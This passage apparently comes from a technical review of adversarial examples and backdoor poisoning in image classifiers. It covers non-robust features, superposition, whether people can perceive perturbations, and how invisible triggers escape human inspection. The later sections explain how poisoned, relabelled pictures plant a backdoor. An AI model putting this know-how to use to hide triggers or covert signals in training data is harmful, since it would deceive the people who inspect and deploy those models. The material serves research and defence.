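| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time there and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The permutation is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would learn to label dogs as trucks, and would get nearly every ordinary picture wrong.

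The new network can recognise real trucks because the perturbations contain a pattern that real pictures of trucks also contain. The first network had learned this pattern from correctly labelled data. The attack added it to pictures of other things, and the new network learned it from those pictures. Information about the labels thus passed from one network to the other through a set of pictures. Anyone checking the set would see that the labels were wrong, but could not tell by looking at the pictures what a network could learn from them.

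The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test and criticise the result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two who were sceptical at first, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced it independently. The size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. With a fixed permutation on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran's networks reached 33.2 per cent with one kind of budget and 23.7 per cent with another, compared with the original 43.7 per cent. All three figures are well above chance, but the results in the table above are nearer the top of the range than the middle.

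Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, examined a different explanation, that the perturbations might carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature says nothing about them at first. The attack then pushes it by 0.1 towards whichever label the picture receives, and a network could learn from this slight correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target set using only ten features that were provably robust. It got 23.5 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, so leakage accounts for some of the 63.3 per cent, and possibly for more than this simple classifier could detect. (Goh sets the figure against 88 per cent, which appears to be the restricted ImageNet result.)

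With the fixed permutation, leakage can't raise accuracy. A cat relabelled "dog" has a feature value of about 0.9, which still indicates a cat, so a classifier that relies on the feature learns to label cats as dogs. Goh's classifier scored 6.8 per cent on that version, below chance. The lower figure of 43.7 per cent is therefore much better evidence than the 63.3 per cent.

Eric Wallace raised another doubt in the same discussion by showing that a network can also learn to classify ordinary pictures from another network's mistakes, or from its guesses about an unrelated set of pictures, without any perturbations. The relabelling experiment might then be another case of a network learning from a trained network's wrong labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept most of this. If a network tends to call green pictures "frog", its wrong labels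 still teach a second network to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs. They argue that the same thing happens with perturbations, and that it could not happen if the perturbations exploited only patterns that are useless on real pictures. Wallace's result widens the concern about signalling, because a model can pass on knowledge through labels as well as pixels. Subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, is a related effect.

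### Why perturbations transfer, and some that do not

Non-robust features offer a simple explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same useful patterns, including the fragile ones, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network reverses it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-permutation set, whose perturbations came from the network ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the set were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it supports the explanation in a test that could easily have contradicted it.

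Nakkiran then showed that not every adversarial example works this way. He trained ten extra networks for the same task and computed perturbations that lowered the sum

L(f, x', t) + average over the ten of L(fᵢ, x', y)

The first term pushes the target network f towards the wrong label t. The second keeps the ten other networks on the correct label y, and so discourages any pattern that networks share. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, he compared these perturbations with standard ones and repeated the relabelling experiment with both:

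| Perturbation | Gets label t from the target network | Gets label t from a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures after training on the relabelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The new perturbations almost always fooled the network they targeted but rarely fooled another network. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned the permuted labels instead, as a person looking at the pictures would have expected.

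He also built a task that involves no fragile patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per value. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed under a change of 0.01, although the same network was robust after a single pass through the data.

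So some adversarial examples are defects of one network. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to deny this. They claim that fixing every defect would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful patterns. They also point out that networks learn nothing from the perturbations that fail to transfer, as they would expect from their account of transfer. This reading of both sets of results seems right.

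A sender could therefore use standard perturbations, which rely partly on shared patterns and may affect networks the sender has never seen. The sender could instead use perturbations like Nakkiran's, which are close to a private code for one network, but would need that network's gradients to compute them.

### How foreign the patterns are

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) thought that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These fragments would be entangled with the robust features, because they occur where the whole animal does, but would look meaningless when a perturbation adds them alone. Although people describe perturbations as noise, the researchers doubted that networks use statistical quirks of the data that have nothing to do with cats or trucks.

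To test whether fragile features are separate quirks, the researchers combined the two earlier constructions. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, so that the networks learned mainly fragile features, and tested them on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the fragile features were separate quirks, the networks should do no better than chance. Networks trained with random targets scored 21 to 23 per cent on CIFAR-10 pictures filtered through robust networks, where chance is 10 per cent. With a fixed permutation, which controls for leakage, the scores were only 11 to 14 per cent. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the controlled scores were 22 to 24 per cent, about twice chance.

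The controlled CIFAR-10 result is weak, and the experiment sets only a lower bound because the permutation also lowers the scores. The ImageNet figures are fair evidence that some fragile patterns belong to recognisable objects. Springer and colleagues also report that networks with some robustness are better than ordinary ones for designing perturbations that transfer to other networks, which fits their view that fragile and robust features share underlying patterns. How much of what the network detects lies in fine detail, at high spatial frequencies, that human eyes discard depends partly on human eyesight.

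### Other ways of training

The networks in these experiments all learned from labelled pictures, but many current image encoders are first trained without labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful under these methods.

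They made a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 by filtering each picture through an ordinary classifier, as in the control described earlier, and a robust version for comparison. They trained networks on each version by each of the four methods, added a simple linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures. The worst of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.31 for the non-robust version, although learning from labels alone had worked well on the latter. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

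Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not "real" features but shortcuts tied to one way of training. That depends on what "real" should mean, since a pattern that predicts labels in pictures the network has never seen is real enough to carry a signal to another classifier. They extracted the features from a network trained on labels, so the test shows that other training methods make little use of that network's non-robust features. Each of those methods has non-robust features of its own, and these transferred poorly too.

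The finding suggests that a sender who uses a classifier to design a covert pattern can expect other classifiers to respond to it, but an encoder trained without labels may not respond unless the pattern is much stronger.

### More features than dimensions

Another line of work looks for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned, rather than in the pictures. A layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer of 512 numbers could hold only 512 features. Networks appear to store many more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so its class directions can't all be at right angles.

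The overlap causes interference. If the features have directions v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over the other features i

In ordinary pictures few features are present at once, and the sum stays small. An attacker can choose a combination that makes it large.

Five classes in a plane are enough to show this. Give cat, dog, truck, ship and frog directions of equal length at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. A picture contains evidence of strength 1 for a cat and nothing else. The cheapest change that brings "dog" level with "cat" alters the evidence for each class in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the step from cat to dog:

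| Class | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Dog | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Truck | 0.00 | −0.81 | 0.22 | −0.25 |
| Ship | 0.00 | −0.81 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| Frog | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.22 | −0.25 |

The evidence is still overwhelmingly for a cat, but the scores for cat and dog are now equal, and any slightly larger change makes the answer "dog". The biggest changes are to truck and frog, which seem irrelevant. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker would need a change about 1.9 times as long and would change only cat and dog.

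*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks of this kind, for which the best attack can be calculated exactly. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction as the best attack. The cosine of the angle between them was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

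Results from the same networks suggest another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When features varied independently in the data, each newly trained network arranged its directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When features were strongly correlated, the correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred.

Evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and reduced the number of dimensions in the last layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the classes other than the source and target with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, and an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the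 score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded but the correlation was 0.16, so overlap between the class directions explains little about those attacks. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, produced a high correlation even without a smaller layer, because the network then used few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

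Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, the packing of many features into fewer numbers, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks packed in more features when each feature was rarer. Vulnerability rose with the packing, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the packing, so the influence ran both ways.

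No one can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoder reconstructed activity more accurately for robust versions of ResNet-18, as expected if those versions pack in fewer features. In the last stage of the network, pictures attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean pictures did. But an attack might activate unusual features for other reasons, and they acknowledge that they could not vary superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed.

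Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack. He used the same toy network but chose in advance which features would be robust, multiplying 30 of them by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

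The match is close, but the set-up makes it likely. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average length of an input, roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take. A network could hardly have kept such features under that attack. The result shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur in a network that reconstructs its input and handles neither classes nor pictures.

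### Observations that would separate the explanations

A new network trained on the perturbed pictures learns something about ordinary pictures only if the perturbations exploit a useful pattern, rather than a defect private to the original network. This test can't distinguish non-robust features from superposition. Gorton and Lewis read the relabelling result as evidence for superposition, arguing that the perturbations contain interfering mixtures of useful features, which a new network could also learn from.

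The two accounts differ over what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern is fragile because it is faint in the data. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in a network that doesn't. Researchers could test this by training a series of networks on the same photographs, giving each more room for its features than the last while keeping accuracy equal, and then attacking each one. If superposition is the main cause, the vulnerability should fade as the features spread out, but it should remain if the main cause is faint patterns.

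The 1,000 failed attacks don't settle this, because the toy data contained no faint patterns to exploit. In the earlier example of cats and dogs that differ by one level per value, a classifier with a single feature has no superposition, yet it is easy to fool. This shows that a classifier can be fooled without superposition, but it doesn't show which cause dominates in a network trained on photographs.

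Another test would send the relabelled pictures as a signal to different receiving networks. How features are stored matters most if only networks that arrange their features as the sender's does can learn from the pictures, while the data matter most if any network able to represent the pattern can. The poor results that Li and colleagues found across training methods hint that storage matters most, but changing the training method changes what a network learns as well as how it stores it. A clean test needs a way to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network without changing anything else, which nobody has yet.

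## Whether people really cannot see the patterns

Researchers often call a perturbation "imperceptible" without testing whether people can see it. The word can mean that a casual viewer does not notice the pattern, that an inspector who has been warned cannot find it, that an observer cannot tell the altered picture from the original when they are side by side, or that the pattern does not affect what people judge the picture to show. These are separate claims, because a viewer may miss a faint grain on a web page but see it easily beside the original, and a pattern that nobody can point to might still influence people's choices.

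How well a pattern must be hidden depends on whether the observer has the original picture. People who check a set of training pictures seldom have an unaltered copy of each one, so an attacker may only need a pattern that they won't find by searching the altered pictures. If the attacker has altered well-known public photographs, though, anyone can compare the two versions.

### Spatial frequency and the eye

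The Fourier transform is a calculation that splits any digital picture into striped patterns that add up to it exactly. Each pattern is a smooth wave of light and dark with its own direction, strength and spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given width. Low frequencies hold broad shading, such as a sky that is brighter than the ground, and high frequencies hold fine detail such as fur, sharp edges and grain. The finest stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, so a picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across.

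How easily people see a pattern depends on its frequency in cycles per degree of the visual field, which changes with viewing distance. People are best at detecting stripes of a few cycles per degree, and under good conditions they can see them at a contrast well below 1 per cent. They need more contrast for broader stripes and much more for finer ones. At around 50 or 60 cycles per degree, the stripes merge into an even grey, whatever their contrast.

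In an experiment reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), people sat 61 cm from pictures 15.24 cm wide, which covered 14.2 degrees of their visual field. At that size, the finest stripes in a picture 224 pixels wide come to about 8 cycles per degree, which most people can see easily. On a phone held at 30 cm, with the picture 3 cm wide, the same stripes come to about 20 cycles per degree and need far more contrast to be seen. How fine a pattern looks therefore depends on the picture's displayed size and viewing distance as well as the pattern's frequency in the file, and zooming in can make fine detail visible again.

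Whether people see a pattern also depends on the image around it. On an even mid-grey, stripes that go one brightness level up and one level down have a contrast of nearly 2 per cent on a typical screen. A perturbation with ε = 1/255 could therefore be visible on a blank background if it formed stripes of the right width. Photographs usually hide such changes because strong texture makes a faint pattern of similar scale harder to see, so the same pattern may show in a clear sky and disappear in grass. Elsayed and colleagues add that a small change can look larger in dark parts of a picture. They also note that sharp vision covers only about the central 5 degrees, so a viewer has to move their eyes to find fine detail elsewhere.

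### What networks get from fine detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and gave each part to a trained network. They show eight test pictures, split at 12 cycles across the picture. In each case, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original and the high-frequency part looks like faint noise, but the network labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly.

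The eight pictures are chosen examples, and Wang and colleagues assume that people perceive only the low frequencies; they did not test it. They also trained new networks on only one of the two parts and tested them on ordinary pictures, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time:

| Dividing frequency (cycles across the picture) | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
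|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks had learned their own training pictures almost perfectly. On this evidence, the low frequencies are far more useful than the high ones, which look nearly worthless.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports a very different result on ImageNet. The researchers removed all but the high frequencies from the pictures, and a network still classified more than 50 per cent of them correctly among 1,000 classes. The remaining patterns were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values before printing them. When they instead kept only the low frequencies, which blurred the pictures into simple blobs of colour, a network classified over 30 per cent correctly.

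Most of the conflict probably comes from how the two groups tested their networks. Yin and colleagues filtered the training and test pictures in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained on filtered pictures but tested on whole ones, which contain strong low frequencies that were absent from the training pictures. The ImageNet result is therefore better evidence that fine detail contains a lot of information about the label. The CIFAR-10 table shows that a network trained only on that detail classifies ordinary pictures poorly. Both results are compatible with another finding by Wang and colleagues, that a network trained on whole pictures learns from the low frequencies first and uses the high ones later to improve its accuracy further.

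### Sensitivity outside the high frequencies

Yin and colleagues found that networks are sensitive to patterns at middle frequencies as well as high ones. The results above have encouraged a belief that networks are sensitive to invisible patterns only at high frequencies, in which case a slight blur would remove the problem. To test sensitivity across the whole range, Yin and colleagues added one striped pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, always with the same Euclidean length, and recorded the error rate for each pattern. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, and ImageNet networks behaved similarly. The stripes were strong, at least 18 brightness levels on average for CIFAR-10, so the experiment shows where the networks are sensitive but not whether people would miss the patterns.

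Training can change which frequencies a network is most vulnerable to. Networks given adversarial training, or trained on pictures with random noise, were much more resistant to high-frequency stripes than ordinary networks but somewhat less resistant at the very lowest frequencies. When Yin and colleagues used noise confined to those lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. Adversarial training also cut accuracy on pictures with severely reduced contrast, which is mainly a low-frequency change, from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. The perturbations that fool an adversarially trained network are also lower in frequency than those that fool an ordinary one.

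Wang and colleagues tested the blurring idea more directly. They smoothed the weights in a trained network's first layer so that it would respond less to fine detail. Under a PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255, accuracy rose from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. The smoothing was crude, but it should have helped more if the vulnerability were all in the fine detail.

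A defender cannot rely on removing one band of frequencies, because the frequencies a network is sensitive to vary. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity from the frequencies in the gradient with respect to the picture, and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Frequency also does not fully explain how networks behave. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent.

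A sender therefore has some choice about how fine a pattern to use. Very fine patterns are the hardest for people to see, but adversarially trained networks also resist them best. Broader patterns may work on such networks, but they are closer to the frequencies that people see well.

### Scores that stand in for a viewer

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so papers on triggers usually report a similarity score computed from the altered picture and the original. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). It comes from the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change over all the values in the picture:

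PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change)

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use PSNR to measure stealth in *IU*, an attack with a separate trigger for each of 1,000 classes, and set a threshold of 30 dB. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. At 30 dB, a picture differs from its original by about 8 brightness levels out of 255 (255 / 10^(30/20) ≈ 8.06). Lin and colleagues report that most earlier "invisible" triggers score between 26 and 34 dB, or about 13 to 5 levels. Many of these triggers are therefore as strong as a PGD perturbation that uses its full 8/255 budget.

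PSNR takes no account of where the change is or what it looks like, as a few cases on a 224 × 224 picture show:

| Change to the picture | Root-mean-square change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one level | 1.0 | 48.1 dB |
| Every value moves by two levels | 2.0 | 42.1 dB |
| Every value moves by eight levels | 8.0 | 30.1 dB |
| A white square of 7 × 7 pixels appears on a black picture | 8.0 | 30.1 dB |

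The white square is very conspicuous, yet it passes the 30 dB threshold. Lin and colleagues' training procedure penalises a trigger only when its score is below that threshold, so the penalty alone would not rule out such a square.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes nearer to human vision. It compares the two pictures in small windows and averages the results. For windows x and y, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, the score is

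SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit pictures. Identical windows score 1. Suppose random noise moves each value up or down by 8 levels. In a patch of grass whose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the score is about 0.99. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 1 level, it is about 0.49. PSNR is 30 dB in both. SSIM thus reflects the way texture hides noise, but the averaging can bury the result. If sky fills a tenth of the picture and grass fills the rest, the whole picture scores 0.94, although the sky may look grainy.

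Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. A program passes both pictures through a trained image classifier, takes the differences between the numbers in several of its layers, and adds them up. The sum is weighted to match people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A score of 0 means that the network's responses to the two pictures are identical. On ordinary distortions such as blur, LPIPS usually matches people's judgements better than PSNR does. But it inherits the classifier's weaknesses, so an attacker who uses LPIPS when calculating a trigger may find one that gets a low score even though the picture looks wrong to people.

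All three scores need the original picture for comparison, so at best they predict whether someone could tell the two versions apart side by side. Even if the average score over many pictures is good, the pattern may be obvious in some of them.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether patterns that fool networks also affect people. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed immediately by a rapid series of random black-and-white masks. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. The researchers computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They set ε to 32 levels because people could notice a perturbation of that size, so the experiment tested whether the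 perturbations influenced people, not whether people could see them.

A strong perturbation might cause errors by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also tested the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. For vegetables the counts were 21 and 23 out of 32, and for spiders and snakes they were 19 and 16 out of 24. The average difference in accuracy from the control was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

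In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with ε = 40 and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups, people chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time. Poor picture quality is a harder way to explain this result. With unlimited time, people could generally still recognise what the perturbed photographs showed.

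### Unhurried choices

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) followed up the 2018 study with much smaller changes, and also tested people without a time limit. Its first experiment, which used brief exposure, has the same number of participants in each group as the 2018 one, so it is probably the same data and shouldn't count as a replication. In the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5 per cent with the perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the large perturbations may partly work by covering up details that people need.

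Their main experiments avoid this problem. In each, around 390 people saw two versions of a photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed a picture of a cat so that networks were more confident it was a cat in one version and less confident in the other. In another, one version was perturbed towards a wrong class, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. People's choices tended to agree with the networks in both experiments.

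The most convincing design used two versions of a picture, perturbed towards different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". People chose which version was more like a cat in some blocks of trials and which was more like a truck in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or the more damaged picture would score exactly 50 per cent over the two questions. With a budget of 2 levels, people chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about on 52 per cent of trials, a small but statistically reliable difference from chance. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3 per cent. The human bias grew with the budget, but when people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

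Such patterns therefore do affect human judgement, at least when people must choose between two versions. But the effect is almost useless for sending a message to a person. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a human choice that is right 52 per cent of the time conveys about 0.001 bits, while a network's choice that is right 85.3 per cent of the time conveys about 0.4 bits. A sender would need hundreds of human answers to convey as much information as one answer from a network.

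The experiments don't establish whether people consciously saw the difference at 2 levels, because nobody asked them whether the two versions differed. The mirrored-perturbation experiment suggests that observers can distinguish some pairs, since the targeted versions were more perceptibly distorted than the mirrored ones in a control. Participants also worked online on their own screens, so their viewing distance and display settings probably varied a lot.

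### Guessing the network's answer

An inspector who can see a pattern might also be able to work out how the network will label it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the labels a machine had given to some odd pictures. Many were abstract designs or coloured static that a network had labelled with high confidence as, for example, a bagel or a robin. Others were handwritten digits with up to 14 per cent of their pixels altered, or photographs with a patch of noise in one corner. In the first experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one for each of 48 designs, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance.

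Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that counting the people who beat chance exaggerates the agreement. With 48 labels on offer for each of 48 pictures, a person who matched the network on two pictures counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By that rule, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and the network gave the same label:

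| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract designs, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract designs, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract designs, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine alternatives | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

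People do better than chance throughout, but in the harder tasks they disagree with the network most of the time. To find out why people agreed with the network at all, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the designs and offered the network's label alongside three others that shared an obvious visual feature. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other labels might be a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, where chance was 25 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent when the other three labels were random. They seem to have been guessing from colour and shape, which is enough to reject "penguin" for an orange curve but not to settle on "volcano".

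The reply is persuasive about how strong the agreement is. Neither study provides much evidence about faint perturbations, since nearly all the patterns were plainly visible. An inspector who finds a visible pattern may get a rough idea of the label it produces, but should not rely on that guess.

### Searching for the poisoned picture

Inspection tests come closest to the situation of someone who checks training data. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, ran one for an attack on artificially generated training pictures. They adopted the protocol used for WaNet, a backdoor attack that warps pictures slightly. They told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like. For each of three datasets, they then assembled 200 groups of five generated pictures, with the trigger in one picture of each group, and asked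 the participants to find it.

Participants who guessed would pick the wrong picture 80 per cent of the time. The measured figures were 80.8 per cent for small CIFAR-10 pictures, 80.4 per cent for a ten-class ImageNet set and 79.5 per cent for photographs of cars, averaging 80.2 per cent. If every participant judged all 200 groups, each figure is based on 4,000 choices and has a margin of error of a little over one percentage point, so the test would have revealed even a slight ability to spot the trigger.

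This is good evidence that a warned observer can fail to find a trigger by eye, and a casual viewer would presumably do no better. But nobody saw the same picture with and without the trigger, so the test does not cover side-by-side comparison. A general briefing also prepares people less well than practice on labelled examples of this trigger. And an inspector with a computer can stretch the contrast or examine the image's frequencies, as some detection methods do.

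Using generated pictures also helped the attacker. Xiang and colleagues note that image generators leave unavoidable flaws, which make a trigger harder to identify. An observer who notices an odd texture in a generated picture has no reason to blame an attacker, whereas the same texture might stand out in a clean photograph.

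## How an invisible pattern becomes a backdoor trigger

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to some training pictures and changes their labels to a target class. Whoever trains the network on these pictures then builds the backdoor without knowing it. An invisible trigger helps hide the attack from people who look only at the pictures, including anyone who later sees the picture that activates the backdoor, but people who check the labels can still notice that they are wrong.

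### The visible patch

Early backdoor triggers were easy to see. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it does well on the customer's own test images. Their first network read handwritten digits from MNIST. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, where ordinary MNIST images are always dark. In one version of the attack, they put the trigger on copies of training images, labelled each copy as the next digit up, and added the copies to the training set. The trained network gave this wrong label to more than 99 per cent of test digits with the trigger. Its error rate on unaltered digits was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network without the backdoor.

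Gu and colleagues then used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a picture of a sticker showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the network labelled 90 to 94 per cent of the altered stop signs "speed limit". Accuracy on unaltered signs averaged 90.0 per cent without the attack and between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent with it. But with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on unaltered speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95 per cent confidence.

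The attacker in this scenario controls all of training, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked. Several later, invisible attacks assume only that the attacker can alter some of the training data.

### Why training learns the rule

Write ρ for the poisoning rate and t for the target label. The loss that the training program minimises is then

L(W) = (1 − ρ) × [average of ℓ(f(x, W), y) over the clean pictures] + ρ × [average of ℓ(f(T(x; τ), W), t) over the poisoned pictures]

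The program searches for weights that fit all the labelled pictures, without treating the two parts of the collection differently.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, write the attacker's problem as one minimisation inside another. In the inner one, training finds the weights that best fit the mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. In the outer one, the attacker wants those weights to classify new clean pictures correctly and to give new triggered pictures the label t. An attacker who can alter only the data has to achieve both aims through the choice of poisoned pictures.

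Suppose the attacker poisons 1 per cent of the pictures in every class and relabels them "truck". Of every 100 dog pictures, 99 are then labelled "dog" and one is labelled "truck". If a network used only what the pictures visibly show, the best it could do would be to give "truck" a probability of 1 per cent for every dog picture. Its loss on each poisoned dog picture would be −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and its average loss over all the dog pictures would be about 0.056. To reduce the average loss further, the network must distinguish the poisoned dog pictures from the others.

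The network can fit all the poisoned pictures with one rule based on the pattern they share, which takes less adjustment to its weights than memorising each picture separately. Each poisoned picture changes the weights that detect the pattern in the same direction, so the changes add up during training. Unlike memorised examples, the rule also applies to new pictures that contain the pattern, which makes it a backdoor.

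### Why clean accuracy barely moves

The new rule has almost no effect on the network's scores for pictures without the pattern. Let s(x) be the network's measure of how strongly the pattern is present in picture x, close to 0 in ordinary pictures and 1 in triggered ones. Suppose training adds 12 × s(x) to the score for "truck". If "dog" leads "truck" by 8 in some picture, adding the trigger puts "truck" ahead by 4. Without the trigger, "dog" still leads by about 8.

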